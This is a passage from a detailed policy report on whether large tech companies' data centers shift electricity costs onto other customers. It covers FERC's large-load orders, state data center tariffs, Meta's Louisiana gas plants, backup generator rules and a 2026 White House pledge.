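Some data centers may also repay more of the cost through separate state rates. Martin and Peskoe describe a contract that FERC approved in December 2024 for the utility AES in Ohio. The data center pays for its connection immediately, while AES puts the cost of network upgrades into everyone's transmission rates. The data center is then supposed to repay that cost through state-regulated rates. The Ohio ratepayer advocate called the protection for other customers "unacceptably ambiguous", but FERC considered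 the objection premature.

Martin and Peskoe understand this arrangement to be fairly common, which seems to conflict with Jacobs's finding that customers paid for only six of 130 connections. The difference may lie partly in what utilities call a connection. If an existing line passes through a campus's new substation on its way to other customers, a utility can treat the substation as part of the shared network, even though nobody would have built it without the campus.

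The Harvard paper reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates. Forty of these concerned special contracts, individual deals between a utility and a large customer. The paper found that regulators often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few opponents took part, and regulators routinely kept the terms confidential.

This shows that regulators often had little basis for accepting the utilities' assurances that no contract had shifted costs to the public, though it doesn't prove that every contract did. The paper gives no national total, and Peskoe told Utility Dive that in many states a subsidy is "impossible to calculate because of the lack of transparency". The $23 million Virginia project is a small example of how costs can shift. Households would pay about half of the cost under the utility's existing rates, although the commission's staff had traced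 the need for the project to one data center.

### How the companies and utilities reply

Lucas Fykes of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that data centers are committed to paying their full cost of service. He argued that Martin and Peskoe had overlooked a December 2024 report by Virginia's legislative audit commission, which found that data centers in the state pay that full cost. According to the same report, their growth would probably raise costs for all customers, because current rates are not designed for large, sudden spending on a few users. Both findings can be true, because a data center can pay everything the current formula assigns to it while the formula assigns much of the new spending to other customers.

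A stronger reply is that large customers help pay for the existing grid, as the companies told the senators in January. The consultancy E3 (2026) argues that data centers can ease pressure on rates because they use power steadily, if their own rates include the right protections. The $600 million example shows when this works for transmission. In its first year, the upgrade adds $57 million to the zone's costs ($15 million in depreciation and $42 million in return). Suppose the zone already spends $400 million a year on its existing network. If the campus covers 5% of the combined cost, it pays about $23 million, and the other customers' total rises by $34 million.

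In a zone with existing costs above about $1.08 billion a year, the campus would contribute more than $57 million, and other customers would save money even under the 5% rule. Whether they save under that rule depends on the cost of the upgrade relative to the cost of the existing network. If the campus paid for the whole upgrade as well as 5% of the existing network, other customers would save $20 million a year even in the smaller zone.

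Utilities have a financial reason to prefer spreading the cost, because if a data center pays for its connection in advance, the equipment stays out of the rate base and the utility earns no return on it. Even so, FirstEnergy, whose Maryland project Jacobs used as an example, asked FERC in June 2026 to require data centers to pay for their transmission connections. Howland (2026), in *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection*, reported that the proposal borrows a method from the gas pipeline industry. A utility can support charging data centers and keep its profit if the data centers pay over time through rates.

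Other utilities have offered contracts that commit data centers to paying their bills for 10 to 15 years. These contracts help if a data center leaves early, but they don't determine which costs go into its bills. In October 2026, *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) still described the protections adopted so far as "half-measures".

### FERC's proceeding on large loads

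FERC has considered a rule that would have settled much of this. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to look at how large electricity users ("large loads") connect to the transmission grid. His department proposed that they pay 100% of the network upgrade costs, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Under that proposal, the campus in the example above would pay the full $600 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists had made a similar recommendation a month earlier, for transmission built to serve a single customer.

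FERC took a narrower step on June 18, 2026, when it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose changes. The orders generally define a large load as a single site that needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC left the original rulemaking open, so it could still act in regions without such an operator.

In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) reached a preliminary finding that PJM's rules appear unjust and unreasonable, partly because they do too little to stop costs from shifting among transmission customers. A "transmission customer" here is usually the utility or supplier that arranges delivery for the data center, rather than the data center itself. FERC suggested two remedies:

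- PJM and its utilities would publish searchable data on the network upgrades that they plan locally for large loads, with cost estimates.
- The transmission customer would sign a cost recovery agreement with PJM and the owner of the wires. It would owe a minimum contribution if the data center used less power than planned or never opened.

Neither remedy would rule out the 5% share. In the parallel order for California, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commission said it did not intend "to alter or call into question existing regional cost allocation methods". If the campus opened on time and used 500 MW, a zone that divides costs by peak demand could still charge the other customers $570 million. The agreement would make more difference if the campus never opened, because it would reduce what the other customers owe from the full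 $600 million to a smaller amount, or perhaps nothing, depending on the minimum. FERC asked for comments on how to structure these agreements and how much financial security to require.

FERC left states to decide how to split the costs between households and businesses, and it expects the published data to help them. State regulators had asked for such information, and Iowa's chair, Martz, said that if states can't see what causes a cost, "we can't assign the cost to the causer". PJM already lists projects and their main causes, such as growing demand, but doesn't identify which ones serve large loads.

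FERC also wrote in the order that it was "encouraged" by the pledge and that developers had "committed to shield retail ratepayers from increased electricity prices". It cited the proclamation, which contains the broader guarantee about household costs, and did not discuss what the second commitment requires. FERC did not make the promise a condition of connecting to the grid.

Consumer advocates from five states objected in July that the PJM order does not address who pays for network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. Before the orders, Kansas regulators had pointed out that the minimum transmission payments their state requires from large users can't protect Kansans if a grid operator builds regional lines for data centers elsewhere that never open. Commissioner Judy Chang doubted that individually negotiated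 agreements would be enough to protect customers, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

FERC originally gave the grid operators 60 days to respond but extended the deadline to mid-November, and they filed on November 16. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that other operators focused on flexible power use, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. The June schedule gives other parties 30 days to comment on the responses, so a final decision would come in mid-December at the earliest.

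A decision in a separate case suggests that FERC will be careful about state authority. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lack matching new generation, partly because it found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). But Commissioner David LaCerte has warned that FERC will use more of its own authority over transmission if states do not act quickly on their rates for large loads.

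## The promise to accept separate rates and pay for unused power

The pledge's third commitment covers the state rates that LaCerte wants. In the White House text, companies "will voluntarily negotiate new, separate rate structures" with utilities and state governments wherever they build data centers. They will pay these rates for the power and infrastructure brought online to serve them, "whether they use the electricity or not". The law firm Perkins Coie reads this as a take-or-pay promise, meaning a duty to pay for reserved power or equipment even if it is not used.

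The promise addresses the risk of stranded costs, but the pledge sets no minimum payment or contract length. "These rates" are the rates the company has negotiated, so a company could agree to pay for half of the capacity it reserves, for only five years, and arguably keep this commitment. That deal would be harder to reconcile with the first commitment, to pay the "full cost" of new supply.

### Companies can offer terms, but regulators approve them

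In January, Microsoft cited a rate class proposed by the Wisconsin utility We Energies as a model. State regulators rewrote much of it in April 2026. According to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff, Makes Improvements to Protect Existing* (2026), they lengthened the minimum contract to 15 years and lowered the size threshold from 500 MW to 100 MW. They also removed an option that would have let data centers pay only 75% of the cost of generating plants. A data center that chose this option would still have paid a new, separate rate, as the pledge describes.

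Contracts for a single customer usually need approval too. A witness told the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) that the contract Google negotiated for its Fort Wayne data center would take effect only when the commission approved it. If a city or cooperative owns the utility, the city council or the cooperative's board normally decides.

Some signatories have backed different terms from those regulators chose. In October 2024, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio received two rival proposals for data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, signed the other, which the commission adopted in July 2025 (*PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025). The Counsel's fact sheet, *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), also lists Meta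 as an opponent of the adopted proposal and argues that the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

This happened before the pledge, so the companies broke no promise. But they negotiated separate rates in Ohio, and if they did the same today, they could say they had kept the first half of the third commitment. The terms a company asks for are better evidence of whether it means to protect other customers than the fact that it negotiated.

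In July 2026, 23 governors signed an addendum to the pledge. They agreed to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", according to the White House text. That qualification considerably limits their commitment, because governors do not usually vote on electricity rates.

### The parts of a large-load tariff

A large-load tariff is a published set of rates and contract terms for very large electricity users. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) calls the newest ones the strongest legal tool now available for protecting customers from the cost of failed projects. Most combine several protections, each covering a risk that the others don't.

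If data centers share a customer class with factories, the factories help cover any costs that the data centers' rates don't cover. A separate class lets regulators work out what it costs to serve data centers as a group. Oregon's regulators created one in May 2026 for customers of Portland General Electric (PGE), as a state law required. In the Public Utility Commission of Oregon's *Order No. 26-154* (2026), they also adopted a formula that assigns the cost of new plants and shared lines to the classes whose peak demand is growing. PGE first wanted to treat an investment as growth-related for only three years, and later for ten. The commission removed the time limit, so the costs stay with the growing classes until evidence shows that the equipment serves a different purpose.

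Regulators also have to decide which customers belong in the class. Minnesota's new class for the utility Xcel Energy comes close to what Meta had asked for in January, because it covers very large new customers in any industry. AEP Ohio's tariff covers only data centers, including cryptocurrency mines. It also counts small facilities at one location together, so a company can't avoid the 25 MW threshold by splitting a 60 MW campus into three accounts.

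**Minimum demand charge.** Large customers pay partly for the energy they use over a month and partly for their demand, the highest rate at which they draw power. Utilities have to build for that peak, so they recover much of the cost of their equipment through demand charges. A minimum demand charge puts a floor under the bill:

billed demand = the larger of actual demand and (minimum percentage × contract capacity)

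A data center that reserves 500 MW under an 85% minimum still pays for 425 MW in a month when its demand peaks at 200 MW.

Under the formula in AEP Ohio's tariff book (AEP Ohio, 2026), the minimum reaches 85% only for sites of about 117 MW or more. A 50 MW data center pays for at least 36.25 MW, or 72.5%. The minimum is also lower while a site is growing. A 500 MW campus that starts with half its capacity must pay for at least 212.5 MW in the first year.

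None of these minimums quite matches the pledge's wording. A customer that uses nothing and pays for 85% leaves 15% of its reservation unpaid. Oregon's regulators considered whether that gap was fair. PGE's data centers use, on average, 79% of their peak demand, so other customers could in theory use the shared plants and lines about 20% of the time. But the spare capacity won't always be available when other customers need it. The commission therefore chose 90% for generation and transmission, halfway between 80% and 100%. It required data centers to pay for all of the local distribution equipment built for them, because customers of that size don't share it.

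PGE had proposed a minimum of 80% and argued that a higher one might keep data centers out of Oregon. A coalition of environmental and community groups replied that a low minimum encourages companies to reserve too much capacity. For the same minimum payment, a company can reserve 12.5% more at 80% than at 90%.

**Contract length.** A minimum payment protects other customers only while the contract lasts. AEP Ohio requires contracts to cover a growth period of up to four years plus another eight years. In Oregon, the term starts at 10 years for 20 MW and rises by a year for every additional 10 MW, up to 30 years at 220 MW. Oregon's commission reasoned that a utility can often find another use for equipment that served a small customer but would struggle to find one for equipment that served a very large customer.

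A customer that wants to leave early pays an exit fee. *Large Load Policy Guide* (Whited, Cherry and Schadler, 2026), written for New Mexico's regulators, recommends that the fee cover all of the utility's remaining unrecovered costs. AEP Ohio's fee is three years of minimum charges, and a customer can't leave until five years after the growth period. With a four-year growth period, the earliest a customer can leave is after year nine. It will then have paid for 9 + 3 = 12 years, the full length of the contract. It gets no discount for leaving early, but it owes nothing for equipment that the utility is still paying off.

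AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* lets a customer instead ask to transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center. The departing customer has to pay for any equipment the transfer would strand.

Utilities ask for collateral because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay an exit fee. The collateral can be cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. AEP Ohio asks for collateral equal to half of the minimum charges over the full contract. If those charges are $30 million a year for 12 years, they total $360 million and the collateral is $180 million.

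Companies are exempt if they have strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the requirement ($1.8 billion in this case). The requirement also falls by one year's charges for every year the customer pays on time. In the example, it reaches zero after six years, when the data center still owes $180 million. AEP Ohio can reassess the requirement if the customer's finances change, but by then the customer may not have the money. Whited and her colleagues consider a credit-rating exemption weaker protection than cash or a letter of credit.

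### A $2 billion plant and a 15-year contract

Even a customer that never misses a payment can leave a large cost behind. Suppose a utility builds a $2 billion power plant for one data center and writes it off evenly over 30 years. The data center signs a 15-year contract and pays the plant's full annual cost until it ends:

$2 billion × (15 ÷ 30) = $1 billion unrecovered

If the data center then closes, the remaining customers normally have to pay the rest. With a 7% return on the unrecovered balance, as in the substation example, they owe about $137 million in the first year ($67 million in depreciation and $70 million in return). Over the full 15 years they pay $1.56 billion, not counting fuel and upkeep.

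Not all of that is necessarily wasted, because the utility might find another data center or use the plant to replace an older one. If the plant is still worth $600 million to the remaining customers, the stranded part of the $1 billion is $400 million. The data center has also paid for the most expensive years, because the utility's return is highest when the plant is new. It has paid $2.61 billion, or 63% of the plant's lifetime cost of $4.17 billion. Other customers then get half of the plant's life for the remaining 37%, which is a good deal only if they need the power.

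The parties could avoid this outcome by signing a 30-year contract, or the data center could agree to pay off the balance when it leaves. The utility could also write the plant off over 15 years, which would raise the data center's first-year payment from $207 million to $273 million. A strict reading of "full cost" in the first commitment would seem to require one of these arrangements. The third commitment does not require any of them, because the duty to pay "these rates" could end when the contract does.

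### Three approved tariffs

The table compares AEP Ohio's tariff with two that regulators in Oregon and Minnesota approved in May 2026. The Minnesota terms come from an announcement by the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026). The last row applies the same arithmetic to a 500 MW site and any equipment with a 30-year life, assuming the customer pays its full annual cost during the contract.

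| | AEP Ohio | PGE, Oregon | Xcel Energy, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW | Data centers of 20 MW or more | New customers of 100 MW or more, and some from 20 MW |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of contract capacity | 90% for generation and transmission; full cost of distribution expansion | 80% of contract capacity |
| Minimum contract | Growth period of up to 4 years, plus 8 | 10 to 30 years, depending on size | 15 years by default |
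| Early exit | Three years of minimum charges, available five years after the growth period | Exit fee | Exit fee based on 80% of contract capacity; 24 months' notice |
| Share of a 30-year asset still unpaid when the contract ends | 60% with a four-year growth period | 0% | 50% |

A signatory could cite any of these tariffs as the kind of separate rate it promised to pay, although the amount left for other customers ranges from nothing to more than half.

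AEP Ohio's tariff covers less than it appears to in the table. Its minimum charges mainly protect customers from the cost of unused wires, because data centers in Ohio can buy their power from competing suppliers. The tariff doesn't cover a power plant that an independent company builds for a data center, and that company bears the loss if the data center leaves.

The Ohio commission tightened the rules for power supply in August 2026. Under interim procedures, a data center that wants to switch to AEP Ohio's default supply must give 180 days' notice. AEP Ohio then buys power for it separately, and the data center pays for the whole purchasing process. If it gives no notice, it pays the full cost of buying its power on PJM's spot market. Without such rules, a data center could leave its supplier when prices rose and push up the cost of the default supply that many households use.

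The tariff also bars new data centers from two pilot programs that base transmission charges on use during one or six peak hours. That closes the peak-hour loophole that Martin and Peskoe described.

AEP Ohio's minimum was 65% before the new tariff, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, warns that the new tariff's 85% minimum, 12-year contracts and steep exit penalties could drive data centers to other states. Ohio would then lose investment, tax revenue and any contribution the data centers would have made to the cost of the existing grid.

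PGE made a similar argument in Oregon. The coalition there answered it well, reasoning that if data centers would refuse to sign contracts for 15 or 20 years, regulators are right to worry that the data centers will leave before paying for what the utility built.

The pledge could have reduced this competition between states, because the companies promised to pay for unused power "wherever they build data centers". A signatory that moved from Ohio to a state with weaker rules would still owe the same kind of payment. But the pledge sets no minimum percentage or term, so the company could accept the weaker rules and say it was paying the rates it had negotiated.

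### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Meta is building a data center in rural Richland Parish, Louisiana, that could eventually need 5 GW of power. The utility Entergy Louisiana is building gas plants to supply it. On August 20, 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three 754 MW plants, totaling 2,262 MW, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy decided to build the plants itself because Meta needed power quickly.

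The settlement divided groups that are often allies. The Center Square reported that the Sierra Club and Walmart backed it, while other environmental groups, consumer advocates and industrial customers opposed it. Commissioner Davante Lewis cast the only vote against it. Foster Campbell, whose district includes the site, said he was for it "1,000%".

In March 2026, the month Meta signed the pledge, Entergy announced a second agreement with the company. Entergy plans seven more gas plants with a combined capacity of more than 5,200 MW, about 240 miles of high-voltage lines, and battery storage. It applied for approval in April. Arbaje (2026), in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks to Entergy's*, calculated that these seven plants and the three earlier ones could supply six times New Orleans's peak demand.

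Entergy argues that its agreements with Meta will save its other customers money. When it began building the first plants, it projected savings of more than $650 million over 15 years, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana Breaks Ground*. It expects the second agreement to save those customers another $2 billion over 20 years. BriefGlance's *Meta Agreement Secures $2.65B in Savings for Entergy Louisiana Customers* reports that Meta will pay for the new infrastructure for its campus and that the agreement includes $140 million for energy efficiency. Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president for data centers, said the company had worked with Entergy to keep its power needs from raising other customers' costs, according to BizMagSB.

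These savings are possible if Meta pays for its own plants and also contributes to the cost of the existing grid.

It is harder to say who will pay for the plants after Meta's contracts with Entergy end. The periods over which Entergy forecasts savings suggest contracts of about 15 and 20 years, although Meta's duty to pay may not cover the same years. If the plants have 30-year lives and Meta pays their full annual cost during the contracts, a 15-year contract would leave half the cost of the first three plants unrecovered, and a 20-year contract would leave a third of the cost of the other seven.

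Meta might renew, and Entergy might find other uses for some of the plants. A growing utility could probably absorb one 754 MW plant, especially if it had an old one to retire. Absorbing ten at once would be much harder. If Meta left because demand for AI computing had collapsed, other data centers would be unlikely to take its place. Under Oregon's rule, a customer this large would have to sign a 30-year contract.

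Arbaje, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, rejects Entergy's claim that existing customers will benefit. Even if the company's forecast is right for as long as Meta is paying, customers could still lose money afterward. A savings estimate that stops after 15 or 20 years leaves out the period when the risk of stranded costs is greatest.

Entergy has made other long commitments to supply the plants. Entergy Louisiana announced a contract with the pipeline company Energy Transfer to transport gas from February 2028 through January 2048. If Meta's first contract started at the same time and lasted 15 years, it would end five years before the gas contract. Entergy would then need another use for the pipeline capacity or someone else to pay for it.

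Hawkins (2026) reported in November, in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven*, that one of the approved plants was already over its original budget. Take-or-pay terms protect other customers from an overrun only if the minimum payment is based on the plant's actual cost. If the $2 billion plant in the earlier example ended up costing $2.4 billion and the payment was still based on the estimate, other customers could owe the extra $400 million even if Meta used every megawatt. The most natural reading of "full cost" in the pledge would include the overrun.

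Objectors wanted more information about how much power Meta really needs, which affects the risk of building too much. A judge recommended letting them subpoena data on power demand and jobs. The Louisiana Public Service Commission rejected the recommendation 3 to 1 in August, according to McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key*.

A day earlier, Hawkins (2026) had reported in *Tracked changes* that Larry Hand, Entergy's vice president for regulatory and public affairs, twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions supporting projects for Meta and Hyundai. This weakens the commission's approval as evidence that the terms are good for customers, though it doesn't show that they are bad. The third commitment depends heavily on regulators, because the pledge leaves them to judge whether a company has offered enough.

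The commission is due to vote on the seven additional plants on December 16, 2026, under a fast-track process called the Lightning Amendment. Opponents say the commission adopted the process without telling the public, and they have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*).

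## The promises on backup generators and local jobs

The fifth commitment covers the hours when the grid runs short of power. A data center can still draw hundreds of megawatts during those hours, even if its owner has paid for every plant and wire it needs. In the White House text, the companies promise to "coordinate with grid operators" on reliability and, whenever possible, to make their backup generation available "at times of scarcity" to prevent blackouts in their communities.

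### Three ways to relieve the grid

The pledge doesn't specify what a company should do with its generators when power is scarce. Suppose a data center uses 300 MW and has 400 MW of generators, because its operator wants spares in case some fail to start. The data center could help the grid in three ways.

| What the data center does | Relief for the grid | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its generators for itself and stops drawing grid power | 300 MW | Fuel, and an air permit that allows the hours |
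| Runs all its generators and exports the surplus | 400 MW | The same, plus equipment to run in step with the grid and the utility's permission |
| Cuts its own power use by a fifth | 60 MW | Computing work that can wait |

The promise covers "backup generation resources", which fits running generators and exporting power. It doesn't mention cutting electricity use, although that would help make the grid more reliable.

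The example also shows why the total capacity of backup generators overstates how much they can help. Unless a data center exports power, it can reduce demand on the grid only by the amount it was drawing. In *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026), the Department of Energy estimated that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation was available nationwide. Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) counts 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia alone, with a total capacity of nearly 27 GW, or about 2.6 MW each. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, and neither shows how much demand would leave the grid if every data center switched to its generators.

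### Diesel engines and the hours they may run

Most of these generators are diesel engines built to run rarely. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't limit how many hours emergency engines can run during an emergency, but it limits them to 100 hours a year at other times, according to Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025). Operators need some of those 100 hours to test the engines.

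Up to 50 hours of the 100, or about 0.6% of the year, can go to supplying power under a financial arrangement with someone else, such as a utility. EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025) attaches conditions to this use. The local grid operator or utility must call for the power under an established reliability procedure, to prevent a voltage collapse or overloaded lines that could interrupt the local supply. The power can serve only the site itself or the local grid, and someone must record who gave the instruction and why.

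High prices alone don't meet those conditions, so a company can't use this allowance to run diesel engines just to leave cheaper power for other customers. The fifth commitment may help prevent blackouts, but it offers households little protection from market prices, which the rest of the pledge doesn't address either.

A utility can still build a program around the 50 hours, as Duke Energy did with PowerShare Mandatory 50. The program lets Duke call on customers' generators when a local emergency is imminent, and EPA confirmed that it fits the rules. A signatory that enrolled its generators in a similar program would be doing something close to what the pledge describes.

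State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, and their limits may differ. On its page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, EPA suggests assuming 500 hours of operation a year when estimating how much a backup generator could pollute. This worst-case assumption doesn't entitle an operator to run a generator for that long. Permitted emissions can still be large. Sierra Club says Amazon's permits in Northern Virginia would allow its generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant. Amazon's actual emissions would normally be far lower because the engines are usually off.

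Data centers often rely on "minor source" permits for their backup diesel generators, S&P Global reported. These permits are for sites that pollute less than certain thresholds, and companies get them faster than major source permits. The EPA has proposed dropping the federal requirement that states give public notice and hold hearings before issuing one. The Sierra Club objects that neighbors would lose one of their few ways to learn about new generators and challenge them. The change could make it harder for people near a data center to learn how the fifth commitment might affect their air.

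Operators may also hold back their generators to protect their own customers. A data center normally draws its power from the grid and keeps its generators in reserve. If it runs on generators to relieve the grid, the grid becomes its reserve just when the grid is least dependable. A long run also burns fuel that the operator may need if a blackout follows. The words "whenever possible" would excuse a company whose permit forbids the extra hours, but they could also excuse one that considers the risk to its customers too high.

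Some of these limits depend on what equipment the company buys. A battery has no exhaust and isn't subject to limits on engine hours, but it runs out much sooner than a diesel generator, which the operator can refuel. The pledge doesn't ask companies to choose backup equipment that is easier to share.

### Emergency orders in 2026

The federal government began demanding backup power before the companies offered it. On January 22, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators that he would order backup generators to run in emergencies if ordinary power plants weren't enough. He relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the same emergency authority that the Department of Energy used to keep the Eddystone units open.

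Two days later, ahead of a winter storm, the Department of Energy issued an order for Texas. *Order No. 202-26-01* allowed the state's grid operator to direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generation as a last resort, meaning just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert. At that level, operators cut power to ordinary customers to keep the whole system from failing.

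The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) reports that seven grid operators requested and received such orders during the winter, and that the department issued seven more over the summer. The department's list, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), includes another for PJM on October 12. In a February statement that Electric Energy Online (2026) republished, the department called the first five orders "the largest demand response program in American history". But those orders made backup power available "if needed", so their scale doesn't show how much anyone used.

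No clear public evidence shows that a data center ran its generators because of one of these orders. The Congressional Research Service wrote on October 1 that the extent of actual use "is unclear". The Department of Energy says backup generation was used in Florida in February, under three orders, but it doesn't say that data centers supplied it. Its summary of one Florida order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), refers only to certain backup units in the service areas of the Florida Municipal Power Agency.

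The closest call on record came in PJM on July 2. Demand reached a preliminary record of 168,158 MW between 5 and 6 p.m., while breakdowns had taken 18,100 MW of power plants out of service. According to Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, PJM warned large customers in three zones that evening, including Dominion's in Virginia, that it might tell them to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. It never gave the instruction. The next day, in *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the department wrote that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to do so.

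Customers that PJM had paid in advance to cut their use in emergencies helped it get through the evening. They reduced demand by about 6,113 MW, according to PJM's preliminary estimate. This was the usual way to reduce demand from large users, and it didn't depend on the pledge or on a federal order to run backup generators.

Unlike the pledge, the orders are compulsory, and they also cover companies that never signed it. According to Hanson, PJM's June order allowed it to have transmission owners cut power to large users with backup generation if that was the only way to avoid outages for homes. A signatory that switched to its generators under such an order would be obeying the law, so the switch would be little evidence of whether it meant to keep its promise.

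The pledge could add something before a grid operator reaches its last resort, when the department's orders don't yet require anyone to act, because "times of scarcity" seems to include those hours. But without an order, a diesel engine normally falls under the 50-hour allowance and its conditions, whereas EPA treats running under an order as emergency operation, with no limit on hours.

Some data centers may also be exempt from the orders. The department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued for PJM in May, excludes backup units that serve critical needs such as hospitals, emergency call centers and defense. A cloud company could argue that its data center runs software for all of these. That argument would be much weaker for a campus that only trains AI models, since the operator could usually pause the training.

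The May order also states that "rate recovery is available", which suggests that some of the cost of complying could end up in the regulated rates other customers pay. The pledge doesn't rule that out, because the companies promised to make their generators available but didn't say they would do it for free. The order also bars the generators from counting as capacity, so PJM can't use them to reduce the number of power plants it plans for.

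Pollution is the main argument against relying on backup generators more often. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, reported that the January orders could expose communities to dangerous emissions, while Wright has played down the pollution from diesel generators. The trade-off is hardest in summer, when hot, still days raise demand for power and help nitrogen oxides turn into smog, so the generators would run when the air was already bad. A few hours of diesel exhaust is probably better than a blackout in a heat wave, but it would be a poor substitute for building enough supply.

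The legal basis for these orders looks fairly secure. In September, a federal appeals court ruled that the law covers only risks that need an immediate response from the department, and threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. The backup orders for PJM lasted days rather than months, and PJM had asked for them.

### Google's agreements to use less at peak times

Google has contracts in which it agrees to use less power when the grid is short, an arrangement called demand response, instead of running generators. On March 19, two weeks after the signing, Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that the company had put 1 GW of demand response into its long-term energy contracts with five utilities: Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy.

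Google carries out the cuts by limiting or delaying some of its machine learning work. A training job can often wait until evening, but a search or a map request can't. Terrell, who leads Google's work on advanced energy, acknowledged that data centers' flexibility is limited and that only certain locations will offer it.

Terrell's announcement gives the total but not the size of each contract. It also leaves out how many hours a year each utility can ask for cuts, how much notice it must give, what Google receives in return and what happens if Google doesn't deliver. A promise to cut 200 MW for 50 hours a year with ten minutes' notice is far more useful to a utility than one to cut 200 MW for five hours a year with a day's notice, but both would add 200 MW to Google's total.

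A small cut can still save a lot. The 1,000 MW data center in the earlier example needed 1,150 MW of dependable capacity, including a 15% reserve. If it can reliably drop to 800 MW whenever demand peaks, the grid needs less:

800 MW × 1.15 = 920 MW

That avoids the need to build 230 MW of power plants. If the peaks last 50 hours a year, the data center uses 10,000 MWh less during them, or about 0.1% of its annual use, and it can do much of the delayed work later.

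This is stronger help than the fifth commitment describes, because a utility can plan around a contract but not around an offer that holds "whenever possible". Google gains too, since the agreements help its new data centers connect sooner. The pledge probably deserves little credit for them, though. Google had announced the Indiana and Tennessee Valley agreements in 2025, and the contracts with three more utilities, which came two weeks after the signing, must have been under negotiation for some time.

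### Hiring and training

The fourth commitment has the least to do with electricity bills. The companies promise to invest in the communities where they build, which "includes hiring from within the local community and establishing programs to develop relevant skills". The White House text gives no number of jobs, sum of money or deadline. *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*, by the law firm McDermott, also notes that the extent of the commitment is undefined.

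"Local" could mean the town, the county or anywhere within a two-hour drive. The text also doesn't address contractors, who employ most of the people who build a data center. A company could say it had hired locally after hiring 50 local technicians, even if its contractors brought in thousands of workers from other states.

Construction jobs and permanent jobs also need separate counts, because a data center needs many people to build it and few to run it. The stated purpose covers both, "from construction to operation". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campus takes 3,000 workers three years to build and then employs 300 people for 20 years:

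construction: 3,000 workers × 3 years = 9,000 years of work

operation: 300 workers × 20 years = 6,000 years of work

The company could announce 3,300 jobs, but 3,000 of them would end within three years. If a fifth of the construction workers and four-fifths of the permanent staff came from the area, local people would get 1,800 years of work from construction and 4,800 from operation. The permanent jobs would then matter more to the community, despite being a small part of the announced total.

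Meta's Louisiana campus would be a good place to make this comparison with real figures, but the state commission refused to let objectors subpoena the company's jobs data.

Most of the companies' announcements around the signing were about training. According to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, Google promised to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 apprentices nationwide. These national totals don't show whether anyone near a Google data center will benefit. Meta's plan is much smaller and more specific. The company started a four-week course in Ohio for fiber-optic cable installers, and graduates receive a license and a guaranteed job offer from Meta. The guarantee makes it easy to tell whether the training led to work, although four weeks isn't enough to train an electrician.

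Training could have some effect on bills. McDermott reports a shortage of skilled workers, especially the line workers who build and repair power lines, and says labor costs have risen by as much as 20% a year in some parts of the country. Utilities hire from the same pool and recover their labor costs through rates. The companies could ease the pressure on rates by training more line workers and electricians than they employ. If they mainly hire people who already have those skills, the local utility may have to pay more to keep its crews, and its customers would cover the difference.

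Some places may have few local people to hire. Developers have chosen areas with spare grid connections but small workforces, and in North Dakota and Texas the worker shortage became so severe that villages were built to house workers from elsewhere.

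## Whether paying their own costs keeps other customers' bills from rising

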